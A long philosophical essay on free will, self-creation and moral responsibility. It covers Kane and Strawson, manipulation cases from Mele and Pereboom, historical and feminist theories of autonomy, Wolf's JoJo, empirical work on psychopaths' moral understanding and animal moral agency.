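Robert Kane accepts that people must be responsible for their characters. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, Kane (2009) defines ultimate responsibility for an action as requiring responsibility for anything that is a sufficient cause or motive for it. If the salesman's character is enough to explain his honesty at forty, he must be at least partly responsible for that character through earlier voluntary actions. This would lead to an infinite regress if every action had a sufficient cause or motive, so Kane concludes that some actions have neither. He calls these self-forming actions, and they are why he thinks free will is incompatible with determinism.

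The salesman might have performed a self-forming action at thirty. He wanted his commission, and he also wanted to stop being a liar. On Kane's account, he was trying to act on both motives, and nothing in his past determined which effort would succeed. Either way, he would have done something he was trying to do, for his own reason. If he told the truth, that choice helped make him honest. His later honesty can then be free even if by forty he could no longer bring himself to lie.

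Strawson asked why the salesman was not merely lucky. Another man could have exactly the same past and make exactly the same efforts, but tell the lie. Nothing about the two men before that moment explains the difference, so it is hard to see how either could deserve heaven or hell for it. Kane can fairly reply that an undetermined success is still a success. Someone who aims a dart at a target and hits it has succeeded, even if chance affected the dart's flight. But this reply shows only that the salesman told the truth on purpose, which Strawson never denied.

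The salesman's motives are also a problem. Kane can say that he is responsible for both because earlier self-forming actions strengthened them. But the salesman must have performed a first self-forming action, presumably as a child, and no earlier one could have strengthened his motives for it. Fiorello (2025) tries to undercut the luck objection by combining self-forming actions with a view of personal identity as a narrative. Even if that succeeds, the motives a person has at the start of the narrative don't come from that person's own self-forming actions.

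### Why self-creation may not be necessary

Compatibilists usually reject step 3. They say the salesman is responsible for telling the truth if he did it for his own reasons and not under threat or compulsion. In their view, he doesn't also have to be responsible for how he came to have those reasons. Strawson thought this changes the subject, because it can't show that punishing anyone is ultimately just. Many compatibilists agree that it can't show this, but reply that nothing else could show it either.

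They disagree about which kind of responsibility people care about, and it isn't obvious that Strawson is right. Hartman argues in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that some parts of common sense support the requirement of self-creation while others contradict it, and that this ambivalence makes the Basic Argument unpersuasive.

In one of Kane's examples, a young man is on trial for beating a robbery victim to death. People in the courtroom are furious with him until they hear about the neglect and abuse in his childhood. Then they shift some of their anger to his parents, but they aren't ready to shift all of it. If self-creation were plainly necessary for responsibility, learning that he did not make his own character should remove the blame entirely. If it were irrelevant, his childhood should make no difference unless it showed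 that he was not in control of what he did.

The Basic Argument seems sound when applied to heaven-and-hell responsibility. It gives us much less reason to doubt that actions show what people stand for, since the salesman's honesty can be attributed to him even if he did not choose the values that first made him want to be honest. Accountability is a harder case because other people may fairly demand that the salesman keep his promises, but it is doubtful that he could deserve to suffer for breaking one merely because of what he is like.

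### Paul and Callard on the music student

Choosing new values is difficult even for someone who isn't trying to create herself from nothing. A student who finds symphonies boring might take a class on classical music because she suspects she is missing something and wants to come to love them. Agnes Callard uses a student like this in *Aspiration* (2018) to ask how anyone can have a reason to acquire a value she doesn't yet have.

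L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why the student's choice is hard to make rationally. The book is about experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is becoming a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it is wonderful, but they are now judging it as vampires, and you can't know what it is like until it is too late to go back. Having a first child is a more ordinary example.

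Suppose, for illustration, that a woman is choosing between a year of concerts and a year of films. By her present values, the concerts are worth 2 and the films 5, so she should choose the films. By the values she might acquire, the concerts would be worth 9 and the films 4, so she should choose the concerts. The expected-value formula does not determine which values she should use. According to Paul, she also cannot work out the 9 for herself, because she has never heard a symphony the way a music lover hears it.

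Paul proposes that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. The student can rationally enrol because she wants to find out. This explains why she signs up, but it doesn't explain very well why she keeps going for the next nine months. By November, when she is struggling to stay awake through Bruckner, she has already found out what the class is like.

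Callard thinks that becoming a music lover is something the student does over those months, not necessarily through a single decision. She calls this aspiration, which means working towards a value that one only partly grasps. The student may promise herself chocolate for staying awake to the end, but she knows that chocolate is a poor reason for listening to Bruckner. Someone who took the class only for an easy grade would see nothing wrong with that reason. The aspiring student hopes to replace it with a better one, which she can't yet state because she is still learning to appreciate what is good about the music.

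Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, meaning they anticipate a value she will properly understand only later. One side of such a reason appeals to her as she is now, such as the chocolate or her admiration for the teacher, and the other belongs to the person she hopes to become.

Callard also used aspiration to answer a dilemma about self-creation that she drew from Strawson. If the student's new love of music follows from what she already valued, she has not really changed herself. If it doesn't follow, she had no reason to acquire it. Callard replied that the student's old values do not have to justify the new one. The student looks up to the music lover she is trying to become and judges her present efforts by that person's standards, as far as she understands them. When she dozes off, she blames herself rather than the music.

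But a recruit to a cult can do the same. The texts bore him, but the members he admires assure him that he will understand in time, and he blames himself when he doesn't. In the end he may be as grateful as any music lover. So approving of a change afterward can't show that it was good. The student is better placed if she can check her progress as she goes. For instance, she might notice in March that a theme has come back in another key, which she would have missed in October. She can also keep her old friends and hear what they think of how she has changed.

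Callard's account weakens step 5 of the Basic Argument, because the student can change for reasons without first having principles that tell her what to become. But it does not give her ultimate responsibility, because she did not choose what made her suspect that she was missing out, perhaps a grandfather who hummed Schubert.

### The salesman's part in his honesty

The salesman did not choose everything that made him want to be honest either. But at thirty he could see that lying did not fit with wanting his children to trust him. He could then adopt a policy of the kind Bratman described, and give his commission no weight when a customer asked him a direct question. At first he probably understood honesty as a way of avoiding shame. Ten years later he might value it for different reasons and think his old ones rather shabby. He might then use his new idea of honesty to criticise other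 things about himself, including some of the values he started with. He can't examine all his values at once, because he needs some of them to judge the others, but he may be able to examine each of them at some point.

Another man who felt the same shame might have gone on lying. Strawson would say that the difference between the two men is due to what each was already like, or to chance, and that neither is ultimately responsible for it. That seems true, but the salesman still changed himself for reasons he cared about, and he would not be honest now without those ten years of effort.

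## Is a person free if others shaped the values they reflect with?

The salesman's dislike of being despised may have come from his parents. Suppose instead that a car manufacturer, tired of complaints, had hired psychologists to plant that dislike in him while he slept. He would still have reasoned the same way at thirty and been just as glad to be honest at forty.

Frankfurt has to count both versions of the salesman equally free, because their desires fit together in the same way when they act. Watson's 1975 theory gives the same result, since it makes freedom depend only on how what a person values relates to what moves him. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, calls such theories internalist, because they make a person's autonomy depend entirely on her present beliefs, attitudes and abilities. Historical theories also make autonomy depend on how she came to have them.

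### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele tested internalist theories in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a thought experiment about two philosophers at the same university. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after careful thought she has decided that many other things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values overnight and erase any that compete with them. Beth is now eager to get to the office. If she asks whether philosophy deserves so much of her life, she reaches the same answer as Ann, because she now judges by Ann's values.

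Most people would say that Ann's way of life is her own and that Beth's new one is not. An internalist could try to justify this judgment by finding something that Beth now lacks. David Shoemaker suggested that victims of mind control can't reflect critically on their implanted attitudes or change them. Weimer replies that a brainwasher can leave the victim's ability to reflect intact. The brainwasher only has to make the new values so central that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom questions the values themselves.

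Beth is a harder case than the hand-washer for anyone who thinks that evaluating one's values is enough to make a person free, because Beth acts on her evaluation and the hand-washer can't.

Beth's case reveals little about blame, because working too hard is not a crime. Mele later described a pair of cases involving killers. In the first, Chuck enjoys killing people, having freely set out when he was younger to overcome his misgivings about torturing animals. In the second, Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists give her Chuck's values while she sleeps. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour George, thinks it over, sees no good reason not to, and kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his murders but Sally is not responsible for killing George.

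### Four ways to make Professor Plum a murderer

Derk Pereboom used manipulation to argue against compatibilism in general. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons, but the source of his selfishness differs from case to case (De Marco and Cyr 2024, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*).

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
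|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason. He would not have killed White otherwise |
| 2 | Manipulators programmed him at the beginning of his life |
| 3 | He grew up in an egoistic society that instilled the same tendencies in him |
| 4 | He developed these tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world with no manipulators |

In an earlier example by Richard Taylor, a physiologist presses a button that gives a man the volition to pull a trigger. A compatibilist can easily call this man a puppet, because he never considers whether to shoot. Pereboom's cases are harder to dismiss because even in Case 1, Plum thinks about what to do, responds to reasons and has higher-order attitudes that agree with his decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*, manipulation cases are a problem for Fischer's theory of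 reasons-responsiveness as well as Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires.

Pereboom's argument has three steps:

1. Plum is not responsible for killing White in Case 1.
2. No difference between any case and the next one could make him responsible in one but not in the other.
3. So he is not responsible in Case 4 either.

Pereboom thought the best explanation for all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control causally determine his decision. If so, nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything in the sense Pereboom meant, which is deserving blame just for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. Philosophers call this basic desert. His conclusion still allows us to say that the murder in Case 4 shows what Plum stands for, and even to lock Plum up to protect other people.

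Pereboom's explanation becomes doubtful if we add a little chance to Case 1. Suppose there was a small undetermined possibility that Plum would faint just before deciding. Earlier causes would no longer determine that he kills White, but he seems no more responsible than before. Pereboom could reply, correctly, that a chance of fainting gives Plum no extra control. But then Plum's lack of control is what matters, and a compatibilist can say that the neuroscientists took away control that people keep when their decisions have ordinary causes.

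In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) looks for this difference in Case 1 alone, arguing that direct manipulation interferes with intentional agency as well as freedom. If the button stops Plum from acting intentionally at all, we learn little from his case about people who act intentionally in a deterministic world, and Pereboom could not argue from Case 1 to Case 2. However, Pereboom could start from Case 2 instead, because a man programmed decades ago can surely act intentionally. Fewer people may feel certain that this Plum is not responsible, so the argument would have a weaker starting point.

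### Holding the victim responsible

Frankfurt accepted that if a manipulator gives a woman a new character, she can be responsible for what she goes on to do with it. He thought the origin of a desire made no difference to responsibility if the person was wholeheartedly behind it and it fit well enough with the rest of her psychology. He pointed out that circumstances beyond our control form all of us, and he could not see why it should matter whether those circumstances were natural forces or somebody's plan.

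Some ordinary cases support him. A man who never cared for children may find within a week of his daughter's birth that he would do anything for her. He did not plan or control this change, but hardly anyone would deny that his devotion is his own. Sally's case differs in one respect, because the psychologists erased whatever might have conflicted with her new values. The father still has his old friends and ambitions, and he has to reconcile them with his devotion to his daughter.

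Some of our reluctance to blame Sally may come from our anger at the psychologists. To test this, philosophers have imagined a woman just like her, Natalie, who undergoes the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm. If Natalie also seems blameless, our anger at the psychologists can't fully explain our reluctance to blame Sally. Both women lost their values overnight and had no say in it.

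In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) defends blaming people like Sally. He discusses another of Mele's examples, in which manipulators turn someone into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert follows P. F. Strawson in thinking that blame responds to the good or ill will people show one another. If a woman knows that an act will injure somebody and still treats her own desire as a good enough reason to do it, she shows that person ill will. Her victim can recognise this without knowing whether she helped form her own values.

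This seems right about what Sally's action expresses at the time. George would have reason to fear her, and if he survived he could hardly treat the attack as an accident. But someone who thinks responsibility depends on how a person acquired her values will ask whether the ill will is Sally's or Chuck's. Fischer suggests that cases like hers make us think about autonomy, which he doesn't consider necessary for responsibility. Sally could then be responsible for killing George even though the values she acted on were not her own. That view is consistent, but it is hard to believe that she deserves as much blame as Chuck when she has had these values for less than a day.

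Michael McKenna gives the best-known reply to Pereboom's argument. He defends what he calls a hard-line response, which resists the judgment that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. In *Resisting the manipulation argument*, McKenna (2014) continues this defence by going through the cases backwards. Someone with an open mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in Case 4, so she should be undecided about him. If Pereboom is right that no relevant difference separates each case from the next, she should also be undecided about Case 3, then Case 2, and finally Case 1.

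McKenna only has to show that Pereboom isn't entitled to assume Plum isn't responsible, not prove that Plum is. But people who feel sure about Case 1 may reasonably use it to settle a question on which they had no firm opinion. McKenna answers that our intuitions developed alongside our ordinary practices, so they may be unreliable in cases where neuroscientists control someone remotely. This is a good reason to treat Case 1 as weaker evidence against compatibilism, but not a reason to blame Plum.

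McKenna has also suggested that a victim of manipulation may be just as responsible for what she does afterwards as anyone else, but responsible for fewer things. Chuck is to blame both for killing people and for having made himself someone who enjoys it, while Sally would be to blame only for the killing. This explains part of the difference people see between them without requiring any change to Frankfurt's account of acting freely.

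### What kind of history could matter?

Some compatibilists would rather say that Beth isn't autonomous and explain why. They can't require people to have chosen all their values, because that leads to Galen Strawson's infinite regress. Mele's condition avoids the regress because it excludes only certain histories. As Weimer explains it, a person does not possess a value autonomously if, among other things, she got it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and as a result she is practically unable to get rid of it. These include the capacities to assess and revise her own values, which the brainwashers bypassed in Beth. Ann may have picked up her love of philosophy from a teacher without deciding to, but she could think about it as it grew.

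Mele also thought that a good history is not enough to make a desire autonomous. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. Unlike Frankfurt's physician, who wanted only to feel the craving, Alice wants it to be irresistible. She succeeds, then realises that the experiment is too dangerous and tries but fails to stop wanting the drug. She controlled how the craving developed, but she no longer controls whether she has it. Mele therefore proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if they can shed it or do not rationally judge it best to do so.

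His historical condition is less useful against manipulators who act early enough. In another of his cases, a goddess called Diana knows the complete state and laws of a deterministic universe. She creates a zygote that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a particular action thirty years later. She doesn't bypass any of Ernie's capacities, because he doesn't have any yet. De Marco and Cyr describe this as an example of a general worry about replies that look for a difference between manipulated and ordinary people. The worry is that an opponent may be able to invent a victim who meets whatever condition a compatibilist proposes.

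Compatibilists could accept that Ernie is responsible, though many people think he isn't. He has had thirty years to learn from experience and change his mind, as other people do, and Diana never interferes again. If his neighbour developed in exactly the same way from a zygote that nobody planned, it is hard to see what the neighbour could do that Ernie couldn't. Sally's case is much easier to distinguish from ordinary life, because she lost abilities and values she already had.

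John Christman has proposed two historical tests. Under the 1991 test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. Beth fails because she was happy with her old life and would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them. But a pianist whose mother made her practise as a child could fail too if she hated every lesson for six years, even though she may now love playing and be grateful that her mother insisted.

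In Christman's later version, a value can be autonomous if the person would not feel alienated from it, or experience it as foreign to her, after reflecting at length on it in the light of an adequate description of how she came to have it. The pianist now meets this condition, but Beth might as well. If a colleague shows her the dean's payments to the brainwashers, she may be furious with the dean and still love philosophy. Similarly, a man whose friends lied to get him to a party where he met his future wife can resent the lie without loving her any less. Beth also has to use the values that the brainwashers gave her to assess what the dean did, and by those values he benefited her.

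Beth may still remember how much she enjoyed her old life, and she may hate the thought that someone else decided what she would care about. If that makes her love of philosophy feel foreign to her, Christman's test implies that she isn't autonomous in loving it, which is the answer most people want. But the brainwashers could have prevented that feeling by also removing her dislike of being used. The test would then count her as more autonomous because they had manipulated her more thoroughly, which is surely backwards. According to Weimer, the problem arises because a person's response to her history depends on her present psychology. Mele's condition handles Beth's case better because it doesn't depend on how she views her history.

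Christman's test does have an advantage for people who never suffered anything so drastic. According to a review of his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks some people's commitments define them so completely that requiring them to be able to reject those commitments would be unrealistic. A devout woman who can't imagine losing her faith may be autonomous if she would still feel at home in it after sustained reflection.

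### The wife who is proud to defer

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife moves to a new city for her husband's career and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She tends not to form her own interests or ideals, and when she does, she thinks they matter less than his. She agrees that women are the equals of men in body and mind, but she believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is proud to do it. Nobody brainwashed her, and she is happy. Deference had frustrated the wife in Friedman's example for years, which at least gave her a reason to question it.

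The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists excessive deference among the hard cases for theories of autonomy. Another is adaptive preference formation, in which people unconsciously adjust their desires to fit oppressive conditions. A girl who loves machines might lose interest in engineering after noticing that no firm in her town hires women, and later say sincerely that she never wanted to be an engineer.

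But people can adapt to bad luck without losing autonomy. A footballer who ruins his knee and comes to love coaching has also fitted his wants to what he can get, but he knows why his life changed and can say what he values about coaching. The girl doesn't know that the firms' hiring practices changed what she wants. If she found out, she might well feel alienated from her lack of interest, so Christman's test seems to work better for her than for Beth.

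It may not help with the Deferential Wife. She could hear the full history of how parents and churches taught girls to defer, and still say she is glad hers did. Frankfurt would call her free as long as she wants to be moved by her deference and could have had a different will. Both philosophers' theories are usually called procedural, because they restrict how people come to hold or endorse their values but not what those values are.

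Natalie Stoljar argued that procedural theories can't capture what she called the feminist intuition, that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous" (quoted in Lee, *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*). On Stoljar's substantive theory, the wife is not autonomous because a false norm about womanhood motivates her. The theory is attractive here because if the wife judges her life by the norm that women should serve their families, more reflection may only make her more confident, just as reflection confirms Beth in her new values.

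Lee sympathises with the demand to look at people's social circumstances but has reservations about Stoljar's version. As stated, the intuition covers too many cases. A woman who becomes a lawyer to spite a father who thought girls should stay at home has a preference influenced by an oppressive norm, but nobody would call her deferential. Stoljar needs to require that a woman accept the norm and act on it. Even then, the deferential wife's husband may accept the same norm. If acting on a false idea of what women are for makes her preferences less than autonomous, it should do the same to his. People who want to blame him for how he treats her must then either say that he can be blameworthy without being autonomous or explain why the same false belief affects only her autonomy.

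Sperry (2020), in *Dupes of Patriarchy*, argues that strong substantive theories such as Stoljar's have epistemological weaknesses. An outsider can't easily tell whether a woman's choice expresses a false norm. Two women may both give up their jobs when their husbands move, one because she believes her work could never matter as much as his, and the other because she has always disliked her job and wants to live near the sea.

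Other feminist theories count oppressive social conditions themselves as limits on self-direction. Khader (2020) objects that oppressed people negotiate with and resist the norms around them as well as internalising them, and that these theories treat having to negotiate or resist as evidence of compromised autonomy. A woman might flatter her husband at dinner every night so that he will pay for their daughter's schooling. Her society unjustly limits her options, but she knows exactly what she wants and why she is pretending, so it would be strange to think she is less self-directed than the Deferential Wife.

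A middle position allows people to hold any values but requires certain abilities, such as recognising good reasons for living differently. Susan Wolf's JoJo, whose upbringing by a brutal dictator left him unable to see that cruelty is wrong, raises a similar question about moral agency. On the middle position, the Deferential Wife's freedom would depend mainly on what her upbringing has left her able to do. Suppose the couple's daughter asks why her father's job always comes first. The wife might take the question seriously, imagine having work of her own, and still decide that she prefers the life she has. Her deference would then be much more her own than if she could only repeat what her mother told her.

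## Does evaluating one's own values make someone a moral agent?

The ability to evaluate one's own desires may not be enough to make someone a moral agent. The Deferential Wife might think seriously about her daughter's question and still choose to defer, and a man might think just as seriously about cruelty and choose to be cruel. Frankfurt allowed for such people when he wrote that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance. Cohen's Mafioso, who endorses a code that requires him to kill, seems to be one of them.

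### JoJo and the sanity condition

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) imagined JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. The boy follows his father around, admires him and comes to share his values. As an adult, he has people jailed, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and he has the desires he wants to have. If he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, his answer is an emphatic yes.

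Frankfurt's theory implies that JoJo acts of his own free will, and on Watson's 1975 account his actions come from his values. Wolf called theories like these deep-self views, because they imply that people are responsible for actions that express their deepest desires or values. She doubted that JoJo is responsible, since it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse* also treats him as someone the standard versions of these theories wrongly count as responsible.

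JoJo did not create his own values, but Wolf did not think that this was the problem, because nobody does. She thought a responsible person has to *be* a certain way, whether or not she had any control over becoming so. Wolf found the missing condition in criminal law, which excuses the insane. As Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, set out her view, it has three conditions:

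1. The person can govern her actions by her desires.
2. She can govern her desires by her deep self.
3. Her deep self is sane, which means that she can recognise and appreciate the world for what it is, including the difference between right and wrong.

JoJo fails only the third condition. A woman with kind parents may have had no more say in her values than JoJo had in his, but she can see what is wrong with torturing people. Wolf could therefore accept that nobody creates their own character without concluding, as Galen Strawson did, that nobody is truly responsible. But Wolf's sanity condition assumes that values can be mistaken. Someone who thinks moral values are only preferences could call JoJo's values unusual but would have no grounds for calling them insane.

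Wolf later described responsible people as those able to do the right thing for the right reasons. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"*, discusses an odd consequence of this view. A person who does wrong deserves blame only if she could have done right, but a person who does right can deserve praise even if she could not have done otherwise. Wolf gave the example of a swimmer who saves a drowning child, and did not think that being able to let the child drown would make the swimmer any more responsible.

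R. Jay Wallace avoided this asymmetry. He required normative competence, his term for the powers to grasp and apply moral reasons and to control one's behaviour by them. These powers are general, so a person can have them even when she fails to use them. A professional ballplayer who drops an easy catch still has the ability to catch, so his team can fairly complain. Wallace thought that people can likewise fairly blame a competent wrongdoer without first settling whether she could have done otherwise at that moment.

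Russell doubts that either view clearly separates JoJo from ordinary wrongdoers. Wolf contrasted people like JoJo with Rose, a professor who watches television when she should be marking papers, and who is to blame because nothing prevents her from marking them. But Rose also acquired her dispositions early in life, and if we knew enough about her upbringing, or how badly she had slept, we might be able to explain why she didn't mark the papers. If every explanation of this kind excused the person, nobody would be to blame for anything.

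Wolf's defenders can reply that explaining why someone failed doesn't show that they were unable to succeed. Rose would probably turn off the television if a student rang in tears about a missing grade, but nothing anyone said would persuade JoJo that his prisoners matter. This seems right about JoJo as Wolf described him, but it is hard to know whether any real tyrant is like that. When Faraci and Shoemaker taught the case, their students found it hard to believe that JoJo could not see that torture is wrong, and people in their survey still blamed him to some extent. Wolf wanted to excuse slaveholders of the 1850s at least partly on the same grounds, although many of them had heard abolitionists explain why slavery was wrong.

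### What his victims can say about him

Suppose JoJo has a gardener tortured for whistling. His order shows that he thinks a man's agony matters less than a moment's irritation. A blizzard could also harm the gardener, but it has no ends or values to criticise. It is hard to deny that JoJo's cruelty is attributable to him. Wolf considered this kind of responsibility superficial. Watson replied that it is one of the core kinds, because people care a great deal about what others reveal about themselves through their actions.

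The gardener's family may also want to hold JoJo accountable by demanding that he answer for what he did. He would respond with puzzled contempt, because nothing in his values gives him a reason to accept their demand. If he really can't see why he should have spared the gardener, it seems unfair to hold him to a standard he has no way of recognising. The family can still call him cruel and try to stop him. Wolf's argument is therefore much stronger against deep-self views as theories of accountability than as theories of attributability.

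P. F. Strawson wrote that when people decide someone is "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense", they stop resenting him and start treating him as a problem of management, treatment and control. Strawson had in mind someone who feels no guilt, remorse or obligation. JoJo doesn't quite fit this description, because he can hold himself to standards, though terrible ones. He might, for example, feel ashamed of having once let a prisoner go.

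### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Psychopaths are the nearest real cases, though they are closer to Strawson's description than to JoJo. Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Some philosophers excuse psychopaths because they think psychopaths do not understand morality.

Much of their evidence comes from a test that psychologists first used with children. By the age of three, children say talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. James Blair gave the test to a small group of prisoners in 1995, and the psychopaths among them did not reliably make this distinction. They tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, even if someone in authority allowed it. Blair suspected they wanted to look reformed so they would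 get out sooner.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive by telling their participants that exactly half the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Psychopaths then sorted the acts as accurately as other people. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that Blair had asked people what they thought was wrong, whereas Aharoni's participants had to work out what most people think is wrong. An anthropologist can list a society's taboos without believing in any of them. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in Aharoni's results, as we would expect if participants were working out a pattern. People with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse, though total psychopathy scores made no difference.

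Other tests have found only small differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some of the studies used sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that would kill five others. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to these dilemmas. Other studies asked people which reasons mattered most in a moral problem, and the correlation was 0.10. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation between people, so it gives little support to the idea that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong.

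The footbridge dilemma is also a poor measure of moral understanding. One person may push the man because she badly wants to save five lives, and another because he sees little wrong with pushing him. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research that separates these motives by estimating how sensitive people's answers are to consequences and, separately, to moral norms. People who score high on psychopathy apparently don't push the man out of any special concern for the other five. Their answers are consistently less sensitive to norms than other people's, and some studies found them less sensitive to consequences too, though several others did not.

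Perhaps psychopaths know what is wrong and don't care. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) found some support for this in 102 students. Their psychopathic traits predicted what they said they would do in a dilemma but not what they judged acceptable. But the students were not offenders, and their choices were hypothetical. *Rational, emotional, or both*, a study of offenders, found no link between total psychopathy scores and moral decisions. In one condition, which involved spontaneous emotion, offenders with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy were *less* willing to sacrifice one person for several (a standardised effect of −0.54), the reverse of the usual pattern.

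None of these tests asks people to evaluate their own desires. A man could sort every act on Aharoni's list correctly without ever wondering whether his wish to cheat his brother was worth having, so we can't tell from his score whether he has any view of who he wants to be.

Psychopaths may find that question difficult if, as Levy argues, they are poor at mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in the past and the future. Someone who can hardly picture himself in ten years' time would struggle to form the kind of long-term policy that Bratman described. If Levy is right, psychopaths may be bad at evaluating their values as well as at being moral agents, so they are not a clear case of people who do the first well but fail at the second. The imaginary JoJo is a much clearer case.

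### Three views about blaming a psychopath

Suppose a psychopath tricks a widow out of her savings and watches with mild curiosity as she cries. He knows that what he did was illegal, and some philosophers think that knowledge is enough to make him responsible to some degree.

In *The Trouble with Psychopaths* (2011), Watson argued that a man like this can be malicious. He has picked out his victim and enjoys getting the better of her, so his action reflects badly on him in a way that a shark's attack could not reflect on the shark. But Watson thought that psychopaths can't take part in the mutual recognition that moral demands depend on. The swindler does not see the widow as someone with any standing to object. His malice is therefore attributable to him, but he is not accountable for it.

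Shoemaker reaches a similar verdict in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) by looking at the emotions involved. The widow might feel contempt for the swindler, which is a response to bad character. She might also be angry, and Shoemaker thinks that someone with this kind of anger demands acknowledgement. She wants the swindler to feel what he did to her from her point of view. If he has no capacity for empathy, he can't do that, so on Shoemaker's view he is not a suitable target for her demand, though her contempt is still fitting.

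Levy would excuse more than either of them. He argues that how much someone is to blame depends on the content of the action, which includes what the agent intended and which facts he took to matter. To intend harm to a *person*, the swindler has to understand what a person is. The widow's savings were part of a life she had planned, and taking them spoiled the plan. Because the swindler barely grasps his own life as something with a past and a future, Levy thinks he can't intend to damage hers in that way. On Levy's view, he shows at most the kind of ill will that an ordinary person shows in harming an animal.

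The three disagree about how much a person has to understand in order to be malicious. For Watson, the swindler is malicious if he sets out to hurt the widow. Levy thinks he must also have some idea of why the hurt matters to her. Watson seems closer to right about the swindler's character, because a man can enjoy a woman's tears without knowing much about what she has lost. But Levy is probably right that a swindler who knew exactly what the money meant to her would be worse.

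Levy's argument also depends on his reading of the psychological evidence. He predicts that psychopaths who are asked the right questions, and have no reason to impress anyone, will deny that certain moral rules bind them. If they sincerely said the rules do bind them, he would have to give up part of his case, though not the argument about persons.

### Cats, elephants and the ability to question a motive

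Korsgaard would say the swindler has obligations to the widow because he can question his own motives, an ability she thinks other animals lack. A fox that wants a hen can't ask whether wanting it is a good enough reason to take it, so on her view the fox can't have moral obligations.

Greenspan draws a similar line using her cat, Rambo. When she calls, he sometimes comes and sometimes only moves his tail. He may be trying to avoid having his claws clipped, so in a sense he decides and has reasons, but none of his reasons is about which desires he wants to act on. A woman who has never cared whether she smokes is also a wanton about smoking, but Greenspan holds her responsible for it because, unlike Rambo, she has a general capacity for reflective self-control and has failed to apply it.

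In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), Mark Rowlands argues that animals can act for moral reasons without evaluating their own values. He discusses Grace, an elephant who tried to lift a dying elephant from another family back onto her feet. Rowlands thinks Grace acted for a moral reason if she acted out of concern for the other elephant's distress. An opponent might say that Grace had no control over her concern because she couldn't step back and assess it. Rowlands answers that assessing a motive is just another mental event. If an animal can lack control over its motives, a person could also lack control over their judgments about their motives. Watson similarly objects that Frankfurt's second-order desires are only more desires.

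Rowlands's reply works well against the claim that reflection alone creates control. It also fits human cases, since a man who jumps into a river because a stranger is drowning has a moral reason even if he never examines it. But Rowlands distinguishes moral subjects, who can act for moral reasons, from moral agents, who are also responsible for what they do. He claims only that animals are moral subjects. He and Korsgaard can therefore agree that nobody should blame Grace if she walks past the next elephant that needs help.

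Moral agency in this sense does not seem to require second-order volitions. Suppose a five-year-old girl pushes her brother off a swing and her father tells her that she shouldn't have. To understand him, she has to see that hurting her brother counted against pushing him, however much she wanted the swing. She doesn't need an opinion about which of her desires should move her. She won't be fully accountable for some years, but Strawson thought that when parents treat young children as responsible, they are rehearsing a practice that gradually becomes genuine.

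JoJo has many opinions about his own desires but can't see his victims' pain as a reason to stop. Higher-order evaluation is therefore not sufficient for moral agency, and in Frankfurt's sense it is probably not necessary either. Korsgaard could object that the girl has already stepped back from her desire when she sees that wanting the swing did not justify the push. That may be so, but then moral agency requires much less reflection than forming a view of who one wants to be.

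## Can people act freely and responsibly without such reflection?

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn, who is about thirteen, judges his own motives and reaches the wrong conclusion. He is floating down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck grew up believing that anyone who helps a slave escape is robbing the owner. As Jim talks excitedly about freedom, Huck's conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't get the words out. He says the man is white, then lets them think he is Huck's father and has smallpox, so they keep well away.

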